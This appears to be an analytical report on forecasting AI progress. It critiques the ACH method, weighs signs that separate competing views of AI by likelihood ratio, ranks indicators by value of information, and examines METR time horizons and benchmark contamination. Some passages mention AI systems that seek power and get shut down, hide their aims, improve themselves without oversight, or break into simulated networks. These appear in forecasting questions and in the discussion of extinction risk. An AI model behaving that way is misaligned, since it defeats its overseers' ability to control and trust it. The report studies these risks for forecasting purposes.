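Random answers would have had an average error of 0.33, so neither group did well. The difference in error between the groups was small enough to be due to chance. ACH made analysts much better at recognising which facts were useful, the skill most needed for choosing indicators, but they didn't turn that skill into better probabilities. Analysts who rated the facts well tended to have smaller errors in the group without ACH, but there was almost no such relationship in the ACH group.

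Neglecting the population shares is probably part of the explanation, since these were the priors and ACH gives no guidance on using them. The rule for adding up evidence may be another part. Analysts following the current version score each item from −2 to 2 and total only the negative scores. In an example from Mandel and colleagues, a hypothesis with four scores of 2 and one of −2 loses to one with scores of 0, 0, 1, 0 and −1, despite having far more support. Dhami and colleagues found that only 5 of the 25 analysts followed the rule, while 19 counted supporting evidence as well.

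The ACH group also had to name future events that would bear on their conclusions, a task close to choosing indicators. Eighteen of the 25 analysts named at least one, for a total of 68. Of these events, 22 could have confirmed the analyst's conclusion, 19 could have contradicted it, and 27 could have done either depending on the circumstances. ACH users were therefore no more likely to look for signs against their conclusions than for signs supporting them.

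ACH gave no advantage when tested with vaguer evidence. Its supporters could object to tests that use exact percentages and a complete list of hypotheses, because real intelligence problems don't come with these. Mandel and colleagues answer that they see no reason why a method that fails on an easy problem should succeed on a harder one. Karvetski and Mandel (2020) tested this in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*. They gave 227 Canadian graduates six cases in which the evidence included words such as "likely" and informants of varying reliability. The cases had no correct answers, so the study measured whether people's judgements were consistent with one another and with their own reading of the evidence. ACH users were also prone to treating evidence evenly balanced between two hypotheses as if it favoured one of them.

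*Critical review of the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses technique* (Wilcox and Mandel, 2024) found six experiments in all and concluded that ACH has little or no overall benefit and may do harm, although parts of it might help. Mandel took part in much of this research, so the evidence against ACH is less independent than the number of papers suggests.

Defenders of ACH mostly value it for making analysts examine and record their reasoning. Gustafson, in *Structured intelligence analysis for the modern military*, values structured techniques because they force analysts to state their reasoning, challenge their assumptions and examine alternatives. Heuer similarly thought that a matrix records how analysts reached a judgement and shows colleagues exactly where they disagree. Coulthart's 2017 review went further and rated the evidence for ACH as highly credible. Mandel and colleagues reject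 that rating because the earlier studies were small and often lacked a suitable comparison group.

The experiments have limits that defenders of ACH can point to. The analysts received all four hypotheses and all the evidence, so the tribe problem did not test whether ACH helps people to think of a hypothesis they would have missed, or to notice that expected evidence is absent. Heuer believed that ACH would have made the agencies consider that India might be hiding its preparations. Fourteen of the 25 analysts without training also drew an ACH-style matrix unprompted, which made the two groups more alike than intended. The training took half a day, and most trainees departed from the method, so the experiment is better evidence about ACH as people practise it than as Heuer designed it. It still undermines the claim that counting inconsistencies leads to more accurate probabilities.

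Simple arithmetic helped much more than ACH did. When Mandel and colleagues adjusted each analyst's four probabilities to add up to 100%, the average error fell from 0.23 to 0.15. Averaging the adjusted answers of all 50 analysts cut it to 0.09, and most of that gain came from the first three people. Some of the gain from averaging is mechanical, because averaging random answers also reduces the error. But averaging also made the analysts' ranking of the tribes more accurate, which it did not do for random answers. A team tracking AI scenarios could therefore keep the matrix as a worksheet, fill the cells with probabilities, state its priors, and average the results of three or more people.

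### Two views of AI compared by their predictions

Likelihood ratios can also clarify a current dispute. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set out one side in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. According to a summary by the technology publisher O'Reilly, they think AI is powerful but will spread as earlier technologies did. Even AGI would take decades to spread fully through the economy, because firms have to integrate it, train staff and satisfy regulators. The opposing view is that AI systems will soon do most AI research, and each generation will speed up the development of the next. Sarma and colleagues use the name "Scaling Maximalist" for a similar position, which holds that present methods need only incremental improvement and that AGI will arrive in the late 2020s or early 2030s.

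The first view mainly concerns how fast AI spreads, and the second how fast it improves. Sarma and colleagues also describe an "Economic Skeptic", who accepts that technical progress may be fast, and even that a takeoff could happen inside AI companies while the rest of the economy changes slowly. An impressive result on a capability test therefore does little to show which of the two views is right. The table sorts some possible signs by what each view implies for the next year or two.

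| Possible sign | AI is a normal technology | AI will soon automate its own research |
|---|---|---|
| Higher test scores and better coding tools | Expected | Expected |
| Many ordinary firms still running trials | Expected | Likely at first |
| AI does more of the engineering work in AI companies | Likely | Expected |
| AI progress speeds up with no matching rise in compute or staff | Surprising | Expected |
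| AI does most of the research, but progress is no faster | Unsurprising | Surprising |
| Many industries outside software reorganise around AI within months | Very surprising | Possible, but probably later |

The first two signs have ratios close to 1, so they barely favour either scenario. The third favours research automation a little. The next two are much more useful because they concern what the research produces rather than AI's share of the work. They would be less informative to an Economic Skeptic, who could accept a takeoff inside AI companies and still expect slow adoption. Only the sixth sign would be strong evidence against slow adoption. It is also expected to appear last, so its absence over the next two years would be weak evidence against research automation.

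*Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (Makrehchi, 2025) proposes five tests of whether AI is following the usual course of a new technology or breaking with it. The tests are whether simple trends still predict performance, whether systems improve themselves without human oversight, whether oversight still reduces harm, whether compute, energy and data still limit progress, and whether society adapts within years or is overwhelmed within months. The self-improvement test separates the two views well, but the trend test does not, because a trend can break in either direction. If AI suddenly fell short of predictions, that would favour a stall, but it would count as a sign of discontinuity under the trend test. Acceleration could also be smooth enough to predict, as in the OECD's Progress Accelerates scenario.

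O'Reilly has its own lists of signs, including one for a scenario of rapid transformation, in which AI can do most cognitive work and transforms the economy within this decade. Some of the signs separate the scenarios poorly. Strong revenue growth at companies that build applications on AI is listed as a sign of normal technology recovering after a market crash, but customers would presumably also pay for these applications if AI could do most cognitive work. Rising energy prices near data centres are listed as a sign of rapid transformation, but any large building programme could cause them, including one that investors later regretted. Job losses across many industries would be stronger evidence, if an ordinary recession did not explain them.

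O'Reilly also called it "a very strong normal technology signal" that Anthropic was likely to reach the stock market before OpenAI. O'Reilly reasoned that Anthropic had found paying customers in software development and a plausible path to profit, while OpenAI was building far more capacity than it could pay for. But the signal is very strong only if Anthropic would be much less likely to list first when AI was about to automate its own research. That is hard to believe, since a company expecting this would want money for compute and might list sooner to get it. If the chances of Anthropic listing first were, say, 0.6 under normal technology and 0.5 under research automation, the ratio would be 1.2, and someone who began at even odds should move only to about 55% for normal technology.

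### Robust signals that separate little

A sign can be reliable and still not help distinguish between scenarios. Sarma and colleagues rate the robustness of six commonly cited signals about the timing of AGI as high, medium or low. They say the ratings assess how consistent and independent each signal is, not how accurately it predicts a date. The ratings also don't measure how well a signal separates scenarios, so the two right-hand columns below add rough judgements of that, using the three scenarios from the worked example.

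| Signal | RAND's robustness rating | Separates Stall from the others? | Separates Continue from Accelerate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute trends | High | Somewhat | Hardly |
| Capital investment | High | Little if it rises, strongly if it falls | Hardly |
| Forecasts of AGI moving closer | High | A little | A little |
| Scaling laws continue to hold | Medium | Yes | Hardly |
| Specific predicted dates | Low | Hardly | Hardly |
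| Forecasts of economic impact | Low | Hardly | Hardly |

Scaling laws describe the regular relationship between a system's performance and the compute and data used to train it. They get only a medium rating because they might not hold for new designs or training methods. Still, a clear breakdown in them would be stronger evidence for the Stall scenario than another year of rising compute would be against it.

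The high rating for forecasts moving closer is open to question. Sarma and colleagues give it because surveys, prediction markets and compute-based models have all shifted in the same direction. In one large survey of AI researchers, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, 13 years earlier than in the previous survey. But Sarma and colleagues warn that forecasters and AI companies share social networks and incentives, so their errors may be correlated. Forecasters who had underestimated recent progress would also bring their dates forward under Continue as well as Accelerate, and could do so shortly before a stall.

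The six signals are mostly inputs, such as money and chips, or summaries of opinion. Research automation isn't among them, although Sarma and colleagues call it the leading indicator most relevant to rapid gains in capability. Current measures of it would probably not rate highly for robustness. Much of the evidence comes from researchers at AI companies, who have incentives to emphasise AI's contribution, and the best data is private.

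Poor measurement weakens a sign by bringing its likelihood ratio closer to 1. Suppose the measure of research automation is right 80% of the time, whether or not a doubling occurred. The chance of a *reported* doubling is then 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.62 under Accelerate, 0.32 under Continue and 0.21 under Stall. The ratio between Accelerate and Continue drops from 3.5 to about 1.9. A reported doubling would still raise the probability of Accelerate from 0.30 to 0.48, while perfectly measured record spending would raise it only to 0.33. Better measurement would therefore be valuable, and Sarma and colleagues suggest that companies could share internal records, such as productivity figures and logs of code changes, with regulators or independent evaluators.

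## Finding and ranking candidate indicators

Likelihood ratios help an analyst compare indicators once someone has proposed them. In *Forecasting AI Progress*, Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues (2020) asked a small group of specialists what research on AI forecasting should cover. Two of the highest priorities were making forecasts useful for action and judging the quality of the available performance measures. Researchers have since looked for candidate indicators by mapping what AI progress depends on, listing the questions that divide experts, and asking people directly what would change their minds.

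### Canaries from causal graphs

In *Artificial Canaries*, Cremer and Whittlestone (2021) use "canary" to mean a milestone in AI research that many later milestones depend on. The term comes from the canaries that coal miners once used as an early warning of bad air. Their three-step method starts from an event that somebody wants to be warned about.

In the first step, experts list milestones leading to the event. Cremer and Whittlestone advise asking people only about what they know firsthand. A machine-learning researcher can describe the limits of the methods they use every day, and a psychologist can say which human abilities machines seem to lack. The organisers then turn each limitation into a milestone. In the second step, the experts draw a causal graph, with an arrow from A to B if progress on A would allow progress on B. They argue about the arrows and vote if they cannot agree.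 In the third step, they look for milestones with many outgoing arrows and for bottlenecks, single milestones that must be reached before an important later one can be.

One of their illustrations concerns AI that performs at the level of an average adult on the mental abilities that economically relevant tasks require. Cremer had already interviewed 25 experts from fields including computer science and neuroscience about what was holding machine learning back. From their answers, Cremer and Whittlestone drew a map with three candidate canaries:

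- Representations that keep the separate features of an input apart, so that a system can recombine them. This would help to unlock grammar, mathematical reasoning, concept formation and flexible memory.
- Flexible memory, which would let a system keep learning and revise old interpretations when new information arrives.
- The ability to use concepts that nobody can see directly, such as number or intention.

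They drew the arrows themselves, without a panel of experts, and call the map far from definitive.

If a canary really is a bottleneck, the event cannot happen before it, so its absence is very reassuring, provided the map includes every route to the event. Its arrival removes only one of several obstacles. Counting arrows is also unreliable, because splitting one poorly understood milestone into three can triple the arrows leading to it. Cremer and Whittlestone expect such maps to need revision as research advances, and a revision could turn an ordinary milestone into a canary.

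A larger difficulty is knowing when a canary has arrived. AI systems now solve open problems in mathematics, so mathematical reasoning, which the map places after the first canary, has clearly advanced a lot. But observers could disagree about whether the canary came first, because its description doesn't specify a test. The map also has no dates, and Cremer and Whittlestone accept that some canaries might appear almost immediately before the milestones they make possible. They would still rather monitor a few false canaries than miss a real one. They also acknowledge that a good map could speed up AI development by showing researchers what to work on.

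### Indicators assigned to cruxes

Sarma and colleagues start from disagreements among experts and look for cruxes, which are questions whose answers would substantially change someone's view of which scenario is likely. The three they find are whether present methods will reach AGI with more compute and data, how quickly AGI-level systems would change the economy, and how quickly AI will improve further once it matches people on key mental tasks. They then choose indicators in each of five domains. Their assessment dates from early 2026, and the last column of the table updates it.

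| Domain | What to watch | Status in early 2026 | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning on new problems | Tests designed to defeat memorisation | Level with experts on some tests, well below them on the most novel | Overtaken in mathematics |
| Research automation | Share of AI research tasks automated, and AI's part in new research directions | Large reported gains in productivity, with humans directing strategy | AI writes most of the leading companies' code and does a growing share of their research |
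| Economic usefulness | Productivity by skill level, depth of adoption | Gains for some workers, none visible in national statistics | Little changed in US productivity figures |
| Compute investment | Cost of training runs, and whether capability keeps rising with compute | Runs costing $100 million to $1 billion | Less informative than it looked |
| Security-relevant abilities | Tests of cyber, biological and autonomous operations | Broad knowledge, limited ability to carry out complex operations alone | Overtaken in cyber operations |

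In October 2026, OpenAI posted solutions or progress on 372 mathematics problems, all from one unreleased model, according to *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (Retraction Watch, October 2026). *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (UK AI Security Institute, December 2026) reported that both models compromised the institute's hardest simulated company network in every completed run without human help, though the network had no active defenders. The economy has changed much less. *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* (US Bureau of Labor Statistics, November 2026) put the yearly rise in output per hour at the low end of its range over the past two years.

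The compute row shows how a sensible indicator can become less useful. Sarma and colleagues expected the most informative evidence on their first crux to come from training runs costing $10 billion or more. But Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in the company's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that better algorithms had been the main source of recent growth in capability, and that outsiders had typically overestimated how much compute the company's models took to train. Someone waiting for a $10 billion run could have missed most of the year's progress in reasoning.

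Starting from cruxes focuses attention on indicators that matter to a real dispute, but a good indicator may not exist. Sarma and colleagues think the question about the economy may be hard to settle step by step. Fast uptake with no effect on national statistics is consistent with both slow integration and the early years of a technology that later transforms the economy. Their five domains don't match the three cruxes neatly. Reasoning and compute both bear on the first crux, and the team added the security domain because it is important in its own right. Most of the indicators lack a date, a threshold or a public source of data.

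### Conditional trees

The Forecasting Research Institute built its list of indicators by asking people what would change their minds. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 experts on AI or related fields and three superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of short-term forecasts, between 2022 and 2023. The researchers asked about AI causing the human population to fall below 5,000 by 2100, which they treated as extinction.

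Each interview lasted about an hour. The interviewee gave a probability of extinction, then suggested events that might happen by an early date, often 2030, and would raise that probability a lot. Each event had to be at least 10% likely. The interviewee chose the best one, added detail, and estimated the probability of extinction if it happened. Assuming that event had happened, they repeated the exercise for a later date and then for a third. The result is a conditional tree, a diagram in which each branch is an answer to one question and leads to a new probability for the outcome. Anyone whose interview produced one of the most valuable questions would receive $1,000.

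A team of writers turned the suggestions into 75 questions with precise rules for deciding the answer. Eight superforecasters, who all thought extinction from AI was less than 1% likely, spent about a minute rating each question. Five colleagues who knew the experts' views gave ratings in their place. The researchers used these ratings to choose a shortlist and later added two questions that the screening had left out, making 13 for full assessment. The forecasters then spent about 20 minutes on each of the 13. Eleven worried experts also took part, but they did not see the two late additions. Each expert answered only a few of the other questions, which received four to six expert answers each.

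### The value of information

To rank the questions, McCaslin and colleagues needed a measure that combines how far an answer would move a forecast with how likely that answer is. They call it the value of information, or VOI. Let U be the outcome and c the sign. Then:

VOI = P(c) × KL(P(U|c), P(U)) + P(not c) × KL(P(U|not c), P(U))

P(U|c) is the probability of the outcome if the sign occurs. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far a new probability p is from an old one q:

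KL(p, q) = p × log₂(p/q) + (1 − p) × log₂((1 − p)/(1 − q))

The value of information (VOI) from a question is zero if the answer does not change the forecast. VOI is highest when the answer reveals whether the outcome will happen, and it then equals the entropy of the forecast, a measure of its uncertainty. McCaslin and colleagues divide VOI by this maximum, so a score of 10% means that the answer should remove a tenth of the uncertainty on average.

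Suppose an outcome has a probability of 10%, which gives a maximum of 0.469. Two possible signs would affect the forecast as follows.

| | First sign | Second sign |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that it occurs | 20% | 1% |
| Forecast if it occurs | 30% | 90% |
| Forecast if it does not | 5% | about 9.2% |
| Divergence if it occurs | 0.222 | 2.536 |
| Divergence if it does not | 0.024 | 0.0005 |
| Value of information | 0.064 | 0.026 |
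| Share of the maximum | 13.6% | 5.5% |

The first sign's value is 0.2 × 0.222 + 0.8 × 0.024 = 0.064, which makes it nearly two and a half times as informative as the second. The second sign has a higher likelihood ratio (81, compared with about 4), but it will almost certainly not occur, and we would learn very little from its absence. About 30% of the first sign's value comes from the more likely case in which it doesn't occur.

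*Quantifying Information and Uncertainty* (Frankel and Kamenica, 2019) shows that the distance between the old and new forecasts does not equal the value of the information for any decision. Kullback–Leibler divergence and entropy pass the paper's test. Counting the percentage points by which each sign is expected to move the forecast would be simpler, but that measure fails the test. It would score the first sign 8 and the second 1.6, a much wider gap.

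Decision analysts use the same name for a different quantity. They compare the expected result of the best decisions with a test and without it, as de Neufville explains in a lecture at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Suppose preparing for the outcome costs 20 and prevents a loss of 100. At a probability of 10%, preparation is not worth its cost. Either sign would justify preparing, so the first is worth 0.2 × (30 − 20) = 2 and the second is worth 0.01 × (90 − 20) = 0.7. If preparation costs 40, the first sign is worth nothing, because a 30% chance is too low to justify acting, while the second is still worth 0.01 × (90 − 40) = 0.5. The sign that is more informative to a forecaster can therefore be useless to a ministry whose only available response is expensive.

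### What the forecasters and experts found informative

McCaslin and colleagues compared their 13 questions with ten of the most popular AI questions on Metaculus and Manifold Markets, two websites where the public makes forecasts. Superforecasters rated nine of the 13 higher than every popular question. Among questions due to be settled by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones (p = .025; chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about one time in 40). Among later questions, they were on average eleven times as informative, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = .10).

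The table gives the superforecasters' five highest-rated questions and four others on which the two groups' ratings differed widely. Scores are shares of the maximum.

| Question | Date | Superforecasters | Worried experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI unintentionally kills over a million people and the response is ineffective | 2050 | 6.34% | Not asked |
| AI systems shut many people out of their money, voting, travel, the internet, housing or jobs | 2030 | 3.55% | 1.26% |
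| Revenue from deep learning, the main current AI method, doubles every two years | 2030 | 1.68% | 0.64% |
| Developers shut down a costly AI system because it seeks power | 2050 | 1.59% | 3.00% |
| Experts judge that a pathogen able to threaten extinction will be feasible and cheap | 2030 | 1.37% | 0.18% |
| Spending on AI is high, but safety looks difficult and gets little political attention | 2070 | 0.54% | 10.19% |
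| No AGI exists that also passes tests of alignment (doing what people intend) | 2070 | 0.37% | 14.71% |
| AI reaches parity with human intelligence (a popular platform question) | 2040 | 0.14% | 4.19% |
| AI systems make over $1 million of purchases a year on their own | 2030 | 0.02% | 0.98% |

The superforecasters mostly valued signs of actual harm. The experts valued these too, but scored signs about alignment highest. The groups sometimes read the same event in opposite ways. If no aligned AGI existed by 2070, the experts would on average multiply their estimate of the risk by 1.5, but the superforecasters would multiply theirs by 0.8. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the superforecasters took the event to mean that there was probably no AGI at all. Adding this question to a list of warning signs without explaining what a "yes" meant would confuse both groups.

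The experts also found the later questions far more informative than those due by 2030, at 5.9% of the maximum compared with 0.63% (p = .043), so for them the early signs on the list were mostly weak. For the superforecasters, the early and later questions differed little in informativeness. VOI does not account for how early a sign appears. The superforecasters' top question was about a million deaths, which would be highly informative about extinction partly because they would already be a disaster of the same kind. That sign would come too late to help prevent the first great harm.

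A few people had a large influence on these averages. One superforecaster saw a 0.5% chance that AI systems would shut many people out of money or voting by 2030, but would raise their probability of extinction from 0.1% to 10% if that happened. That answer alone scored 25%. Without it, the question's average would fall from 3.55% to about 0.5%, behind four of the other 2030 questions from the interviews. Those questions would still average roughly six times the score of the popular ones. The advantage over popular questions is therefore better supported than the ranking within the list, because no difference between any two questions on the list was statistically significant.

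### The value of discrimination

A question can be very informative to two people without bringing them any closer together. McCaslin and colleagues therefore also used the value of discrimination (VOD), which measures how far the answer should narrow a disagreement. They define the disagreement between two forecasts by how far each diverges from the other, using the same KL formula in both directions. Then:

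VOD = disagreement now − expected disagreement once the answer is known

The expected disagreement is the average of the disagreement after a "yes" and after a "no", weighted by the chance of each answer. If the two people also disagree about those chances, the calculation uses the geometric mean of their odds.

Suppose Ana thinks an outcome 20% likely and Ben thinks it 2% likely.

| | Chance of "yes" | Forecasts after "yes" | Forecasts after "no" | Expected disagreement |
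|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question 1 | Ana 50%, Ben 50% | Ana 35%, Ben 3.5% | Ana 5%, Ben 0.5% | Rises by about 6% |
| Question 2 | Ana 50%, Ben 5% | Ana 35%, Ben 30% | Ana 5%, Ben 0.5% | Falls by about 80% |

The two questions are equally informative to Ana. On the first, she and Ben would move in the same direction and stay just as far apart in relative terms, so the VOD is slightly negative. The second is much better for settling their argument, because Ben does not expect a "yes" and would move most of the way to Ana's view if it happened. For a team whose members disagree about AI, questions like the second are probably the most useful to agree on in advance.

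The question about AI systems shutting people out had the highest VOD among the 2030 questions in the initial screening, though colleagues stood in for the experts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a related study that the institute ran with 22 forecasters and experts who disagreed about the danger. According to McCaslin and colleagues, the less worried participants in both studies tended to value questions about concrete harms, while the more worried tended to value questions about advanced capabilities and alignment. The eight superforecasters had taken part in both studies, which limits how far the results confirm each other.

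### How far to trust the rankings

The sample is tiny, and the groups differ in their level of worry as well as their expertise. The experts put the chance of extinction at about 17% on average and the superforecasters at 0.25%, so it is unclear whether their ratings differ because of their training or their worry. There is also no strong reason to prefer either group's judgement. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and experts performed about equally well overall on 38 questions settled by mid-2025. This is some evidence about their short-term accuracy, but very little about the accuracy of their forecasts for 2100.

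The scores also measure how much people predict they would change their minds. Someone who says that an event would double their estimate may not double it when the event occurs. Conditional forecasts are also hard to make. Many of the superforecasters' first answers implied that the sign and extinction together were more likely than extinction alone, which is impossible, and they were asked to correct these answers. Two superforecasters also raised their estimates about fourfold between July 2023 and a follow-up survey that began in February 2024, though none of the listed events had happened. McCaslin and colleagues think news or the exercise itself may have caused this.

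The screening may have discarded better questions. For questions due by 2030, the ratings from the experts' stand-ins had a strong negative correlation with the experts' own. The question about AI systems making purchases was shortlisted only as a random pick from the bottom half, yet it came second in the experts' ratings of the 2030 questions.

The comparison with popular questions is also a rather easy test. People often forecast on these platforms because a question is interesting in itself, and the platforms were not trying to find signs of extinction. McCaslin and colleagues offered a prize for informative questions and adjusted some thresholds to make the answers less predictable. A fairer comparison would be with a list written for the same purpose by a few well-informed people in an afternoon. If that list scored nearly as well, the 24 interviews would be hard to justify. McCaslin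 and colleagues think most future users should hold shorter interviews and write only one or two questions from each.

The ranking also does not carry over to other outcomes. A labour ministry worried about job losses would need to repeat the exercise with job losses as the outcome, and the question about AI purchases might then rank much higher.

### The pull towards what is easy to count

Some indicators get attention because the data is available. Test scores, revenue and chip sales have historical records, are published regularly and are hard to dispute. It is much harder to record whether AI developers understand their systems, or whether an AI system is hiding its aims. Cremer and Whittlestone complained that projects measuring AI progress followed many indicators without systematically trying to establish which mattered most.

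The platform questions show a similar tilt toward capabilities and investment. McCaslin and colleagues sorted them by topic and found that 48% of the labels concerned AI capabilities or investment, 12% alignment and 7% harms from AI. The shares for the interview questions were 36%, 20% and 20%. Some of the most popular platform questions were almost useless as signs of extinction. One about AI-made films and one about language models playing chess both scored 0.00% after rounding. McCaslin and colleagues conclude that governments that mainly monitor capabilities and investment may be overvaluing those signs, at least for judging the risk of extinction, but call the evidence weak because few experts took part.

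Indicators that are easy to count can still be good ones. Gruetzemacher and colleagues recount that in 1995 Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig extended a line through the ratings of chess programs since 1965 and correctly predicted that a program would surpass the best human player in 1997. The rating worked because it measured almost exactly what they wanted to predict. Revenue from deep learning, also easy to count, ranked second among the superforecasters' 2030 questions.

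Making a vague idea precise can produce a question that has a clear answer but measures one person's opinion. One interviewee suggested a great advance in interpretability, the study of how AI systems work internally. This became a question about whether Chris Olah, a researcher in that field, believed progress had been in the top fifth of what had been expected. Another interviewee suggested advanced AI that plans and understands its strategic situation, which became a question about whether Joe Carlsmith, who had defined such systems, was at least 90% confident that one existed. Having a panel answer the same question every year would reduce the dependence on an individual and show whether the members' views were diverging.

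A team can avoid favouring indicators just because they are easy to measure by writing down what it wants to know before it looks at any data. It can then choose the closest available measure and record what that measure leaves out. For example, if the question is whether AI could run a research programme without people, the share of code that AI writes is easy to count, but it leaves out the choice of what to study, which Sarma and colleagues still attributed to humans in early 2026. The team can then ask a panel about that choice, and avoid mistaking a rise in AI-written code for an answer to the original question.

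### Later uses

The interview method has had some further use. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) opened ten questions to the public on 12 August 2024, the day the study came out, and the series runs to 2100. The Forecasting Research Institute also tried the method on baseball games, which let it compare predictions with outcomes that arrive within hours rather than decades.

Language models may make the questions easier to write. *The promise of conditional forecasting for parameterizing our models of the world*, an essay on work from 2023 and 2024, describes a small contest at a forecasting conference. Half the room wrote questions that would help to predict the share of marriages that will be same-sex in 2050, and the other half rated them by a version of VOI without knowing their source. On average, questions from a specially trained version of GPT-3.5, a model now several generations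 old, scored higher than questions written by people. But the scoring treated inconsistent forecasts as a sign that a question had made someone think, so a confusing question could also have scored well.

Canaries have been tested less. Cremer and Whittlestone described their method as a prototype, and the 2024 reprint of their chapter still contains only the two illustrative examples. A better test of the conditional trees will be possible in 2030, when the first questions reach their resolution dates. McCaslin and colleagues propose asking the same people for new forecasts then, to see whether their views change as much as they predicted.

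## Measures of AI capability and research automation

Until the first questions in the conditional trees resolve, anyone tracking AI scenarios has to rely on existing measurements, which are mostly tests of what AI systems can do and estimates of how much they speed up AI research.

A benchmark score is usually the percentage of tasks that a system gets right. Scores make systems easy to compare, but a rise from 60% to 80% could reflect a large or small gain in ability, depending on which tasks the system newly gets right. Percentage scores also cannot exceed 100%. METR's time horizon avoids this limit, in principle, by converting results into hours of human work.

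### How METR estimates a time horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the procedure. The tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt most of them, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. For the rest it relies on estimates. Each AI system then attempts every task six times, and METR fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the human time:

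P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

Here t is the time a person needs to complete the task, h is the 50% time horizon, and k sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, that chance is one half.

GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, had a 50% horizon of about 137 minutes. Hobbs and colleagues put its 80% horizon at 26 minutes. These two horizons imply a k of about 0.83. On the resulting curve, GPT-5's chance of success declines gradually with task length, from 67% on a one-hour task to 39% on a four-hour task and 26% on an eight-hour task.

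The horizon measures how difficult tasks are by how long they take people, not by how long the AI works on them, which is usually much less. The 50% chance of success is an average across tasks. On tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human times come from people who are new to the task. Someone who already knew the code would be faster, so METR suggests thinking of a two-hour task as two hours' work for a new hire or a freelancer.

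Marcus objects in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that a 50% success rate is a low bar, because the main weakness of these systems is unreliability. METR's 80% horizons are much shorter but have grown at a similar rate, which partly answers him. Horizons at higher success rates are very hard to measure. METR (2026) estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly varied tasks in each band of task lengths, with far fewer than 1% of them broken. If 2% of the tasks were broken, no system could score above 98%, and every system would have a 99% horizon of zero. Extending GPT-5's curve gives a 99% horizon of about half a minute, but there is little reason to trust the curve that far out.

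### When the OECD's scenarios separate

The OECD's four scenarios differ in how fast the time horizon grows after 2025. The table applies their growth rules to software tasks, starting from GPT-5's 137 minutes in August 2025 and assuming that the first doubling takes seven months. The figures are in hours.

| Scenario | August 2026 | August 2027 | August 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress Stalls | 4.6 | 4.6 | 4.6 |
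| Progress Slows | 6.7 | 15 | 26 |
| Progress Continues | 7.5 | 25 | 81 |
| Progress Accelerates | 7.9 | 36 | 265 |

After one year, the three scenarios with continued growth are within 20% of one another, and measurement error is far larger than that. METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks from 170 to 228 in January 2026, but the upper bound for Claude Opus 4.5 was still 2.3 times the estimate. If growth follows the scenarios' rules, a measurement in 2026 therefore has a likelihood ratio close to 1 between, for example, Progress Slows and Progress Continues. By August 2028, neighbouring scenarios differ by a factor of three or more, which even a rough measurement could detect.

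In February 2026, METR measured a time horizon of 12 hours, compared with the about four hours implied by even the Progress Accelerates scenario. This is not strong evidence of lasting acceleration, because a single jump can be followed by either fast or slow growth.

Hobbs and colleagues call the 10% acceleration rate in the Progress Accelerates scenario relatively arbitrary, and nobody can yet check it. Changing the rate moves the scenario's date by years. The scenario would arrive in 2027 at 30%, in 2034 at 3%, and in 2037 with no acceleration.

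The units can also mislead. The extrapolation stops at 43,830 minutes, labeled a month, but this is a month of 24-hour days. It equals about 730 hours, or 18 weeks of full-time work. Likewise, the 24 days that Progress Continues reaches by mid-2030 are 576 hours, or about 14 weeks of full-time work.

Software is also only one of the seven kinds of task with extrapolated time horizons. In 2025 these horizons ranged from under two minutes for operating a computer to 12 hours for science questions, and the horizon for autonomous driving was doubling only every 20 months. A team that tracked only software would learn little about when AI could take over office administration or deliveries.

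### Saturation

A benchmark is saturated when the best systems pass nearly all of it, so further improvement barely changes the score. In its February 2026 progress report, METR (2026) called its own enlarged task set nearly saturated. Only 31 of the 228 tasks took a person eight hours or more.

To locate a system's limit, METR needs both tasks that the system can do and tasks that it cannot. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks, so the data set only a very loose upper bound on its time horizon. Understanding AI reports a range of 5 to 66 hours and concludes that the apparent acceleration in those months could be real or a statistical artefact.

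On 8 May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its list and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. That is the latest entry, so the list has no horizon for the strongest systems of late 2026. The 16-hour limit also makes the measurements less useful for distinguishing Progress Continues from Progress Accelerates, which only diverge clearly above 16 hours in the table above.

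Marcus points out that the existing tasks can still measure improvement at 80% success, so the 80% horizon is sensible to watch while METR develops longer tasks. Errors in the human completion times are another problem near the limit of what the tasks can measure. METR (2026) estimates that correcting these errors could cut the best systems' 50% horizons by about 30%, though the cut could plausibly be anywhere from zero to 60%.

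### Contamination

If a benchmark's questions and answers appear in a system's training data, the system can recall answers instead of working them out. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) tested for this with new problems written to match the style and difficulty of GSM8K, a widely used set of school mathematics problems. Several families of models did worse on the new problems. Models that were more likely to reproduce the original questions word for word tended to show a larger drop, which suggests that they had partly memorised those questions. The strongest models of the time showed little or no drop.

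METR keeps about 85% of its tasks private, which allows a similar check. Excluding the public tasks changes most 50% horizons very little, but it lowers Claude Opus 4.6's by 40%. METR traced the drop to high scores on a public set of AI research tasks, and those scores seem legitimate. A gap between public and private scores therefore warrants investigation but doesn't prove contamination.

### Goodhart's law

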